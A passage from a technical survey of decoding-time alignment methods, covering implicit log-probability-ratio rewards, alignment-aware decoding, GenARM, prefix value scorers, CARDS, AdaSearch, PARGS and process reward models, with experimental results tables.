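| A: "ask your doctor" | −4 | −20 | −24 | −1.0 |
| B: fluent, wrong reassurance | −20 | +12 | −8 | 0.6 |
| C: accurate, with the right warning | −48 | +28 | −20 | 1.4 |
| D: long and flattering | −165 | +34 | −131 | 1.7 |

The tuned model still makes the wrong answer B about 160,000 times as probable as C. Tuning raised C's log-probability by 16 relative to B's, but B started 28 ahead. A worse response stays more likely whenever its log-probability lead under the untuned model exceeds the reward gap divided by λ. Berdoz and colleagues point out that this happens even when the reward is exact, so it is not reward hacking.

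The ratio removes B's lead and ranks C above B. It also ranks the flattering answer, D, first, because it recovers the reward used in tuning, including that reward's mistakes.

Apart from the constant, λ times the tuned model's log-likelihood equals the reward plus λ times the untuned model's log-likelihood. Scoring by the tuned log-likelihood therefore also favours text that is probable under the untuned model. The ratio removes this preference, so a method that maximises the ratio needs some other protection against strange text, such as drawing candidates from a fluent model or excluding improbable tokens.

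### Scores for single tokens

Each model's probability for a response is a product over tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = Σₜ log[π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / p(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)].

A program can stop this sum at any token and use the result as a score for unfinished text.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to trust such partial sums. If tuning solves the objective exactly, λ times each term equals any reward for that token plus the change in the text's value, which is an estimate of how the response will turn out. A partial sum then measures how much the expected outcome has improved since the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the total future reward to expect after an action. The paper shows that the numbers a language model feeds into softmax always form a Q-function for some reward, and that DPO fits that reward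 to people's preferences.

The evidence from 2024 was modest. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores identified the incorrect words and changed little elsewhere. In a larger test on 256 prompts, they used beam search to maximise the likelihood under a tuned 2.8-billion-parameter model, not the ratio. Using five beams raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which they interpret as over-optimisation of the reward.

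### A small pair that steers a large model

The ratio can come from two models other than the one that writes the text. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small tuned model and its untuned version to steer a much larger model. At each step, the large model writes K continuations of L tokens for each of W unfinished responses, and the search keeps the W results with the highest log-ratio under the small pair. With W = 1 and no limit on L, this is best-of-n. Because the small models only score the text, the method also works when the large model has a different vocabulary or is available only through a commercial interface that hides its probabilities.

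The paper's first tests used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 tuned on artificial preferences generated by a known reward function. The log-probability ratio between the tuned and untuned GPT-2 then guided a search over the outputs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. In summarisation, the search beat best-of-16 sampling scored by the same ratio and nearly matched tuning the large models directly.

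The second set of tests used everyday requests from AlpacaEval 2.0 and existing pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Scoring with one pair raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-turbo from 34.4% to 37.9%, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The small tuned model's own win rate was only about 10%, so a model can improve the output of a stronger one. Using the same ratio to select among complete responses improved the strong models little, if at all.

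Emulated fine-tuning, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues use as a baseline, applies the ratio to every token. It samples the next token with probability proportional to

p_large(yₜ) · [π_small(yₜ) / p_small(yₜ)]^w,

where all three probabilities depend on the text so far and w sets the strength. In the three-token vocabulary from earlier, the large model's probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. Suppose tuning changed a small model's probabilities from 50%, 30% and 20% to 30%, 60% and 10%. The ratios are 0.6, 2 and 0.5, and at w = 1 the large model's probabilities become 44%, 54% and 2%. The second token overtakes the first because tuning doubled its probability in the small model.

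This method requires all models to share a vocabulary. With a well-chosen strength, it beat weak-to-strong search at making film reviews more positive, but it did worse at summarisation. Zhou, Liu and colleagues suggest that replacing single words is often enough to change a review's sentiment, while a good summary depends on choices that span many tokens.

### GenARM and a learned next-token reward

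Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, removed the untuned small model. Their reward is the log-probability of the response under a learned next-token distribution q, which they train on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The next token then has probability proportional to

p(yₜ) · q(yₜ)^(1/λ).

Any reward r can be converted into a log-probability, which is never positive, by subtracting log Σ exp(r), with the sum taken over all responses. The resulting probabilities sum to one. The subtracted amount is the same for every response to a prompt, so no preference changes. A suitable q therefore exists for every reward, but training may not find it.

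GenARM needs one pass through each of two models per token. On 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses 48% of the time and those of a DPO-tuned model 45% of the time. The rest were ties. GenARM also won about two thirds of comparisons with two methods that apply ordinary reward models to unfinished text. One of those methods took 131 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while GenARM took 7.

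Whether GenARM looks better than best-of-n depends on the opponent and the length correction. Xu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter reward models to steer Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In direct comparisons, GenARM beat best-of-16 with an ordinary reward model at every size, while generating one response instead of sixteen. Against GPT-4's responses, best-of-16 had a higher length-controlled win rate than both GenARM and a DPO-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to best-of-16's short responses, which the length correction favours when the opponent's responses are long. GenARM still had a higher uncorrected win rate than best-of-16.

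GenARM can also balance several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by training one q for each and weighting them. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that separately trained rewards may conflict when added together, and that every extra reward model slows generation. They instead use a single reward model that takes the goal weights as an input. Part of its added parameter matrices stays the same for all users, and a small matrix computed from the goal weights adjusts the rest. They report that this model matches the requested balance more closely and needs less compute at inference.

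### Alignment-aware decoding

The most direct way to use the ratio is to pick the token with the highest ratio at every step. Berdoz and colleagues do this with a DPO-tuned model and its untuned version, and call the method alignment-aware decoding. Without a restriction, it usually produces degenerate text. In an invented example, the response so far is "Taking ibuprofen with these tablets is", and there are three possible next tokens.

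| Next token | Untuned model | Tuned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| risky | 10% | 30% | 3 |
| banana | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100 |

Greedy decoding with the tuned model picks "safe". The token "banana" has the highest ratio, because a tiny increase in a tiny probability is a large relative change. The method therefore first discards every token whose probability under the tuned model is less than α times that of the most probable token. At α = 0.1, the cut-off here is 5%, which removes "banana" and leaves "risky" with the highest ratio. The program appends "risky" and repeats the process until the response ends. An α of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best in a test on three datasets, and the paper uses 0.1 in its main experiments.

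The experiments covered six preference datasets and four models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. For each dataset, a tenth of the training pairs was used to train both the DPO-tuned model and a picking model, a reward model that selected the winner in best-of-2. A separate grading model scored the output of every method. For four datasets, the grading model was trained on the full training set, including the DPO pairs. For Skywork and Nectar, it was an existing external reward model. The table gives the grading model's average scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Scores are comparable only within a row.

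| Dataset | Greedy, tuned model | Best-of-2 | Emulated fine-tuning | Alignment-aware decoding | Its win rate over best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.98 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 2.22 | 85% |
| Argilla | 2.55 | 3.16 | 4.65 | 5.90 | 86% |
| OpenRLHF Mixture | 4.93 | 5.60 | 6.84 | 7.60 | 85% |
| HH-RLHF | −1.08 | −0.91 | −0.98 | −0.34 | 61% |
| Skywork | 13.64 | 14.15 | 15.57 | 19.27 | 76% |
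| Nectar | 2.12 | 2.64 | 3.30 | 3.70 | 93% |

Alignment-aware decoding also had the highest average score for the other three models on every dataset. Its gains depend on using the right untuned model. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced it with a smaller general-purpose Llama model, the score fell from 5.90 to at most 2.79 on Argilla and from 19.27 to at most 13.08 on Skywork, close to the score of plain greedy decoding.

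The sampling baseline in these comparisons is only best-of-2. This roughly matches the computation of alignment-aware decoding, which runs two models for every token, but it shows little about best-of-n at the sizes people use. A separate comparison on three datasets went up to n = 50. On Skywork, best-of-4 matched alignment-aware decoding with about twice the computation. On Argilla and Nectar, even best-of-50 fell short, including in a version that selected candidates with the grading model itself. Alignment-aware decoding evidently writes text that the tuned model would rarely produce by sampling. A high score for such text could reflect better quality or an error in the grading model, so judgments from other sources matter.

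A study with 40 human raters found smaller gains over greedy decoding. The raters made 502 comparisons between responses from a 3-billion-parameter model tuned on Skywork. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to best-of-2 in 73.5% of cases, to emulated fine-tuning in 70.8%, and to greedy decoding with the tuned model in 58.7%. Even if the comparisons had been split equally among the paper's four baselines, about 125 each, 58.7% would barely be distinguishable statistically from an even split. Beating best-of-2 was not difficult, since it ranked last overall, below even greedy decoding with the untuned model.

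The strongest outside evidence comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models that its developers had already tuned with DPO. With GPT-4-turbo judging responses to the 805 AlpacaEval requests, alignment-aware decoding beat greedy decoding in 71.5% of comparisons for the 7-billion-parameter model and 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter model. It beat emulated fine-tuning, which amplifies the same log-probability ratio, in 58.1% and 55.8% of comparisons, respectively. Much of the benefit therefore comes from amplifying the ratio, and picking the highest ratio adds less.

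Other results are weaker:

- With the smallest Qwen model tuned on Nectar, GPT-4 preferred plain greedy decoding with the tuned model in 56% of comparisons.
- The main experiments trained only small added matrices. When Berdoz and colleagues tuned all the weights of two Llama models, alignment-aware decoding had the highest score in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They suggest that full tuning absorbs more of the preference signal into the model and leaves less for decoding to extract.
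- With a model tuned by reinforcement learning on Skywork, the method scored 3.0, compared with 7.2 for greedy decoding and 10.4 for best-of-2. On Argilla and Nectar it still helped.

The derivation of the implicit reward holds for any model that solves the KL-regularised objective, however it was trained. The failure with reinforcement learning therefore suggests that real training sometimes falls well short of the solution. DPO at least fits the ratio to preference data, which reinforcement learning does not do.

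### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

An explicit reward model, which has its own scoring layer, tends to rank new responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, even when both start from the same language model and are trained on the same pairs with the same loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

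An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, as Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* This rules out one explanation for why implicit reward models do worse than explicit ones, which was that they must learn both skills because raising a response's reward also means raising its probability. The ratio measures relative change, so a correct answer whose probability rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ can get a high score even though the model still never produces it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the model could not generate any valid routes.

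Their own explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. Updating an explicit reward model's scoring layer changes the score of a new response according to how similar the model's internal state for that response is to its states for the training responses. These states partly encode meaning, so a paraphrase of a preferred response usually gains too. Updating an implicit reward changes the probabilities of particular tokens. The probabilities at one position must sum to one, so raising the probability of "yes" after a question takes probability from alternatives such as "certainly". A response with the same meaning can therefore lose reward because it uses different words.

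Razin, Lin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They trained explicit and implicit rewards to score four responses that expressed agreement above four that expressed disagreement. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This fits the idea that making one wording more probable can make its synonyms less probable.

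With real preference data, the differences were smaller but still large in some cases. The table gives average accuracy for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
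| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on one set of mathematics problems, the implicit reward was barely better than guessing on a different set. But after training on chat, it was 10 points more accurate than the explicit reward on mathematics and code, and Razin, Lin and colleagues do not establish why. The two studies' results also differ on new pairs from the training dataset. The 2024 experiments found no gap between the two rewards, while the 2025 experiments found a gap of 10.6 points on UltraFeedback.

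### Ranking errors and decoding gains

A reward that misorders more than a third of new chat pairs can still improve decoding, because decoding requires a different comparison from the accuracy tests. The tests compare complete responses that may express similar content in different words, which is where the implicit reward is weakest. Alignment-aware decoding compares a few plausible next tokens after identical text, and can adjust at every step. An ordinary reward model learns to score only complete responses, so using it to compare next tokens would take more computation.

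For choosing among complete responses, the evidence favours an explicit reward model over the log-probability ratio, which serves as an implicit reward. Lin, Seto and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they used each kind of reward to label a model's own responses for two more rounds of DPO. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. A developer who already has a DPO-tuned model and its untuned version can still use the ratio when no suitable reward model exists.

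The ratio's reliance on wording also affects how to interpret the decoding gains. When asked which dog breed is smallest, a tuned model using alignment-aware decoding named the Chihuahua, then gave its height and weight in two systems of units and described its build and head. Berdoz and colleagues present this as closer attention to the question, but the ratio may equally have favoured words typical of the detailed answers that raters like. Their tests used reward models, GPT-4 and human preferences, all of which can favour such a style, and did not score responses against known correct answers.

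## Scoring responses that are not yet finished

The log-probability ratio gives a score at every token, but it requires a preference-tuned model. To steer with any other reward, a program has to estimate how a response will turn out before the model finishes it. Suppose an answer to the ibuprofen question begins "Many people take both". The model may go on to wrongly reassure the user or to give the right warning, and the program must score the opening before the model has written either.

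### The value of a prefix

A prefix is the beginning of a response, up to some token t. Its value is the average final reward if the reference model writes the rest:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = the average of r(x,y) over the complete responses y that p writes from that beginning.

Suppose the model continues "Many people take both" with the wrong reassurance B (score 0.6) 75% of the time and with the accurate answer C (score 1.4) 25% of the time. The value of the opening is then 0.8.

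A program could estimate the expected reward of an unfinished response by generating several endings for it and averaging the rewards of the completed responses. With 10 candidate tokens at each of 100 positions and 8 endings for each candidate, one response requires 8,000 endings. A prefix scorer is trained to predict the expected reward without generating these endings.

The value of a prefix is also the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Ordinary sampling therefore leaves the expected reward unchanged on average. Steering raises it by choosing extensions with above-average values.

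### Two ways to train a prefix scorer

Mudgal and colleagues compared two ways to train a prefix scorer for controlled decoding. The simpler one, regression, comes from a 2021 method called FUDGE. The reference model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that final score from every position in the text. Each target reflects only one possible ending, but the mean minimizes average squared error, so with enough samples the scorer learns the value.

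The alternative, bootstrapping, sets the target for an unfinished prefix to the average of the scorer's current estimates for its one-token extensions, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Only complete responses have the actual reward as their target, and information about the reward spreads back to earlier prefixes during training. This method can learn from responses that other models wrote, but it still needs the reference model's next-token probabilities.

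If a prefix's next token leads to a reward of 3 with probability 0.3 and to 0 otherwise, regression trains on a target of 3 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest. Bootstrapping uses a target of 0.9 every time, provided the scorer already gives the extensions accurate values. If those values are wrong, the errors pass back to earlier prefixes.

In a test that used response length as the reward, the regression scorer's predictions were much noisier than the bootstrapped scorer's. The regression scorer did poorly at choosing blocks, while the bootstrapped scorer matched best-of-n.

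### The average ending and the exact value

Next-token reweighting, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/λ), solves only the token-by-token version of the KL-regularised objective. The whole-response objective leads to a different rule. Its solution is the tilted distribution, and adding up the tilted probabilities of all responses that begin with prefix s and token z gives

π*(z|s) ∝ p(z|s) · E[exp(r/λ)],

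where E is the average over the reference model's endings after z. The exact rule therefore uses

W = λ · log E[exp(r/λ)]

in place of V.

These two quantities can rank prefixes differently. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to a reward of 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are 1 and 0.9, so V is higher for the safe prefix. At λ = 0.5, which doubles every reward inside the exponential, W is 1 for the safe prefix and about 2.40 for the risky one. If both prefixes are equally likely under the reference model, reweighting by V gives the risky prefix a probability of 45%, while the tilted distribution gives it 94%.

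W is never below V, because the exponential gives high rewards extra weight. W approaches V as λ grows, and in this example both give the same prefix the higher score only when λ is above about 9.8. As λ approaches zero, W approaches the highest reward of any possible ending.

V undervalues risky prefixes because it is calculated as if the reference model will finish the response unaided, whereas the program will keep choosing among candidate blocks. If the next block settles the outcome and the program keeps the best of four, it has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting the reward of 3. The risky prefix is then worth 2.28 on average, and a blockwise search should choose it too.

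Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticise controlled decoding on similar grounds. In their example, one prefix leads to rewards of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The average rewards are 0 and 4, so the scorer favours the second prefix, even though the best response begins with the first. Their scorer, FaRMA, instead scores a prefix by the highest reward it can lead to. Training alternates between the usual Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and a loss that pulls each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions.

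This goes to the opposite extreme, because the best ending counts in full however unlikely it is. At λ = 1, W is about 5.3 for the prefix with even odds, so the exact rule also ranks it above a guaranteed 4. If the ending worth 6 had a probability of only 1%, W would fall to 1.4, but the best-ending value would still be 6. Taking the maximum over a whole vocabulary also tends to select the most overestimated score.

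A scorer could learn W itself by regression on exp(r/λ). But in the example with rewards of 0 and 3, the targets at λ = 0.5 would be 1 and 403. With smaller λ or a wider range of rewards, a few rare responses would dominate training.

### What controlled decoding achieved

The claim that blockwise selection needs up to ten times fewer candidates is based on the experiment that used length as the reward. Using small PaLM 2 models from Google, Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing among 6 continuations per block gave about the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete responses. This is plausible because one choice among 50 has a divergence bound of 2.93, and three successive choices among 6 have a total bound of 2.88. Blockwise selection generates 6 tokens for each token it keeps, compared with 50 when choosing among complete responses.

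Blockwise selection is well suited to increasing length because each block can add to it, whatever the other blocks contain. Helpfulness does not build up this way, and the results were weaker. With a larger PaLM 2 model as the judge, blockwise selection substantially improved helpfulness and harmlessness but did not match best-of-n at the same divergence. It also fell short of best-of-n on summaries. Next-token reweighting improved helpfulness and harmlessness only slightly.

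Inaccurate prefix scorers probably account for part of the shortfall. When ranking complete responses, both scorers agreed with human choices on about 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training targets. They are unlikely to do better on unfinished responses.

The scorers transferred well between models, although in theory each new model needs a new scorer because V depends on the reference model. Without retraining, a scorer trained for the smallest PaLM 2 model performed about as well as best-of-n at steering one larger model for length and another for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also worked with a DPO-tuned model, where 8 candidates per block gave about the same balance of win rate and divergence as 32 candidates from the untuned model. With 4 candidates from the DPO-tuned model, blockwise selection and best-of-n were equally good.

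### Applying a full-response reward model to prefixes

Training a prefix scorer takes extra data and computation, so some methods apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. ARGS (2024) does this at every token. It reweights the most probable next tokens, using the reward model's score in place of a prefix value, and then either samples one or picks the one with the highest combined score.

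*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the scores a reward model gives to unfinished responses can be arbitrary. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of complete responses, so a reward model can fit the preference data perfectly whatever scores it gives to prefixes. In the paper's example, a reward model scores complete responses correctly but gives 0 to all unfinished text. Training would not correct this, and using the model to guide decoding would have no effect on the output until the last token.

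This theorem describes what training permits, but real reward models are unlikely to be that extreme. A reward model uses the same weights to score finished and unfinished text, so an opening that insults the user will probably score badly because complete insulting responses do. Researchers still have to measure how informative prefix scores are.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested reward models on unfinished responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of responses, based on helpfulness and harmlessness. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and checked whether the reward models still gave the preferred one the higher score. The models did so 57% of the time at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, compared with 50% for guessing.

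No scorer could reach the 100% that Xie and colleagues treat as ideal, because the first few words often reveal little about which response will be better. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, standing in for human raters, compared the truncated responses and agreed with the final preference less than 45% of the time at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50. Part of the problem is therefore the missing text, which a better reward model would not fix.

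Steering with these scores can make answers worse. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, ARGS lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5% and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's from 61.5% to 55.0%.

### Complete segments

A reward model might score unfinished text more reliably if the text stops at a natural break. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) bases a method called CARDS on this idea. A language model's next-token predictions are usually less certain at the start of a phrase than in the middle, so CARDS ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token distribution passes a threshold. It also ends a segment that reaches a maximum length, such as 32 tokens.

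The reward model then scores all the text so far, including the new segment. If the score reaches a target, the program keeps the segment. Otherwise it keeps the segment with probability exp((score − target)/β), where β sets the tolerance for low scores. If it rejects the segment, it draws a new one. The target rises as the response gets longer because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF, the reward model was more accurate on these segments than on fixed-length ones, and almost as accurate as on complete responses. The segment scores also correlated more strongly with the final reward. These results are consistent with the theorem, which allows prefix scores to be uninformative but doesn't require it.

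The next table compares CARDS with ARGS and with best-of-n using 20 candidates. Calls are passes through the language model or the reward model for one response, and times are for 100 responses.

| Reference model and method | Calls | Minutes | Score from the selecting reward model | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, plain sampling | – | – | 5.80 | 5.26 |
| Llama 7B, best-of-20 | 2,580 | 235 | 7.65 | 5.80 |
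| Llama 7B, ARGS | 5,248 | 239 | 7.85 | 5.82 |
| Llama 7B, CARDS | 873 | 76 | 8.30 | 6.28 |
| Mistral 7B, plain sampling | – | – | 5.05 | 7.05 |
| Mistral 7B, best-of-20 | 2,580 | 237 | 7.61 | 7.45 |
| Mistral 7B, ARGS | 5,248 | 244 | 8.85 | 7.57 |
| Mistral 7B, CARDS | 576 | 48 | 12.49 | 7.65 |

CARDS had the highest scores and took at most about a third as long as best-of-20. For Mistral, it beat best-of-20 by 4.9 points when scored by the reward model that chose the segments, but by only 0.2 points when scored by GPT-4. The gains in safety were also small. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 93% of the time with CARDS and 95% with best-of-20. For Mistral, the rates were 63% and 67%.

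### Fixed blocks and early choices

*Adaptive Blockwise Search* reports that fixed blocks can work without special segmentation. Its method, AdaSearch, generates 128 tokens in four blocks of 32. On 50 HH-RLHF prompts, the Pearson correlation between the score of the text so far and the final reward was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The scorer for this task was a general reward model trained on human preferences, although the paper calls it a process reward model. The experiment therefore tests the same shortcut as ARGS, but with longer stretches of text.

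The correlation of 0.97 is high partly because three of the four blocks are already written by then. The first block's score, with a correlation of 0.51, accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the final reward. Some of that may come from differences between prompts, which do not help a program choose among openings for the same prompt.

Choices nevertheless matter most in the first block. The variance of the candidates' scores fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. AdaSearch therefore draws more candidates early. Its main schedule uses 64, 32, 16 and 8 candidates in the four blocks, while a uniform schedule uses 30 in each. Both generate about as many tokens as best-of-n with 30 complete responses.

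The table shows win rates against plain sampling, judged by GPT-4.1 and averaged over the paper's eight language models. The early and late columns are each averages of three schedules.

| Task | Best-of-30 | Uniform blocks | More candidates early | More candidates late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 70.5% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 72.5% |
| HarmfulQA (harmlessness) | 79.1% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% |
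| IMDb (positive film reviews) | 80.8% | 84.7% | 86.1% | 80.2% |

Most of the gain over best-of-n comes from selecting in blocks, which adds 4 to 7 points. Drawing more candidates early adds another 1 to 2. Selecting in blocks also raises the bound on KL divergence from 2.4 for one choice among 30 candidates to 9.7 for four such choices, so some of the gain may come from moving further from the base model.

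These tasks also make it easier to choose among responses early, because the first sentence often shows whether a response complies with a harmful request or refuses it. In a long proof or program, the decisive step may come much later.

### Training on partial text

The most direct fix is to train the reward model on unfinished text. Rashid and colleagues cut both responses in a preference pair to the same length, keep the original label, and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the shortened pair. Repeating this at many lengths lets the preference data constrain the scores of prefixes. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefixes' scores predicts how often responses that start with one are preferred to responses that start with the other. Rashid and colleagues call the resulting decoding method PARGS.

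The labels are crude because a good response can begin worse than a bad one. The scores also depend on which endings happen to be in the dataset. In a counterexample from the later FaRMA paper, the best response shares its opening with two poor ones. The opening wins one comparison out of three and gets a low score, even though it leads to the best response.

Rashid and colleagues tested PARGS on summarization with GPT-2 Large, dialogue with Llama 2 7B, and general requests from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, trained on complete responses, scored the output. Scores are comparable only within a column.

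| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding, token by token | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on partial text helped a great deal with summaries. In dialogue, PARGS led ARGS by 0.09, which was less than the standard error of either score. Best-of-10, which scores complete text but requires writing ten responses, was far ahead on dialogue and UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 preferred it to PARGS on both.

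### Process reward models

In mathematics, many developers use a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. A reward model that scores only complete solutions is called an outcome reward model. A common way to label a step is to have a language model write several continuations from the end of that step and count how many reach the correct answer. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the fraction that succeed is a direct estimate of the prefix's value. A process reward model trained on these fractions is therefore a prefix scorer that works at the ends of steps.

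Xie and colleagues instead adapt an existing outcome model, so they don't need to generate continuations. Their method, SP-PRM, cuts preference pairs at random points, as PARGS does, but then checks the shortened pairs with a second reward model. It discards a pair if the second model scores the beginning of the losing response higher, and gives more weight to pairs on which that model is confident. Without this check, the steered output became less varied and sometimes repetitive, as in a recipe that ended "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

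After training, reward models gave the higher score to the beginning of the preferred response about 55% of the time when they saw 5 tokens and 65% when they saw 50. Very short prefixes remained almost as hard to judge as before. Training had a clearer effect on GSM8K accuracy.

| Method | Llama 1B, outcome model | Llama 1B, SP-PRM | Llama 3B, outcome model | Llama 3B, SP-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
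| ARGS | 45.5% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 61.0% |
| Beam search over blocks | 57.5% | 61.0% | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| CARDS | 53.0% | 58.5% | 62.5% | 65.0% |
| Best-of-16 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

The adapted scorer improved every method. With ARGS, it recovered most of the accuracy lost to guidance but still left the models below their unguided scores of 54.0% and 61.5%. Best-of-16 with the original outcome model beat all three methods guided by SP-PRM, so on these short problems, waiting to score complete solutions helped more than scoring partial ones better.

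### Scorers that report their own reliability

Labels from sampled continuations are noisy. If a step's true chance of success is 50% and the language model writes 16 continuations, there is a 21% chance that fewer than 6 or more than 10 of them will succeed. An ordinary process reward model is trained to predict the observed fraction as if it were the true chance, and at inference it gives a single score with no estimate of how reliable that score is.

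Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a scorer that gives two numbers for each step. The first, μ, is the estimated chance of success. The second, κ, sets how concentrated a Beta distribution is around μ. (A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a quantity between 0 and 1.) Training maximises the probability of the observed count of successes, with an added penalty for high κ when μ is far from the observed fraction. The uncertainty about a step is

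σ = √[μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)].

With μ = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.2 if κ is 3 and 0.05 if κ is 63. Two steps can therefore have the same estimated chance of success even though one estimate is much more reliable than the other.

In best-of-16 selection, the scorer, BetaPRM, averages μ over a solution's steps and subtracts a penalty for steps with high σ. The tests used versions of it built from four different models, on four benchmarks of problems with images, mostly in mathematics. Selecting with BetaPRM gave an average accuracy 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than selecting with an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data. BetaPRM was no better overall at identifying individual wrong steps, so the improvement comes from how it ranks whole solutions.

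Reliability can also guide how much to generate. In a second experiment, the program drew candidates in batches and stopped when a cautious estimate for the best candidate exceeded an optimistic estimate for every other candidate. Otherwise, it went back to a weak or uncertain step in another strong candidate and generated new continuations from there. This method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than a fixed best-of-16 and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. A version that used only the scores of an ordinary process reward model generated even fewer tokens but was less accurate on all four benchmarks.

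The scorer learns κ from problems with checkable answers, so the results provide little evidence about how well it scores helpfulness or harmlessness. It may also give wrong scores with high confidence on unfamiliar text. Cross-checking with a second reward model, which a later section covers, does not rely on the scorer's own estimate of its reliability.

### Cost per token and block size

Token-by-token steering generates only one response, but ARGS, PARGS and tokenwise controlled decoding call the scorer once for every candidate token, so 10 candidates add ten scorer calls per token. Rashid and colleagues estimate that steering with a small reward model adds 4.3 times the compute of plain sampling for GPT-2 Large, but only 0.47 times for the much larger Llama 2 7B. Best-of-10 adds 9 times the compute in both cases. Token-by-token steering therefore adds little compute only when the scorer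 is much smaller than the language model, and a small scorer may judge unfinished text less well.

FaRMA avoids the repeated calls by scoring every possible next token in one pass, as GenARM does. Rashid and colleagues compared it with the other methods on summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and dialogue from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The times are for 100 summaries and 50 dialogue replies.

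| Method | Calls per summary | Minutes | Reward | Calls per reply | Minutes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | – | 2 | 0.98 | – | 2 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding, token by token | 663 | 29 | 1.15 | 698 | 27 | 1.24 |
| ARGS | 657 | 32 | 1.46 | 790 | 26 | 1.41 |
| PARGS | 642 | 31 | 1.56 | 845 | 31 | 1.63 |
| CARDS | 338 | 17 | 1.73 | 438 | 20 | 1.92 |
| FaRMA | 107 | 5 | 2.05 | 180 | 5 | 1.80 |
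| DPO-tuned model | – | 2 | 2.08 | – | 2 | 1.73 |

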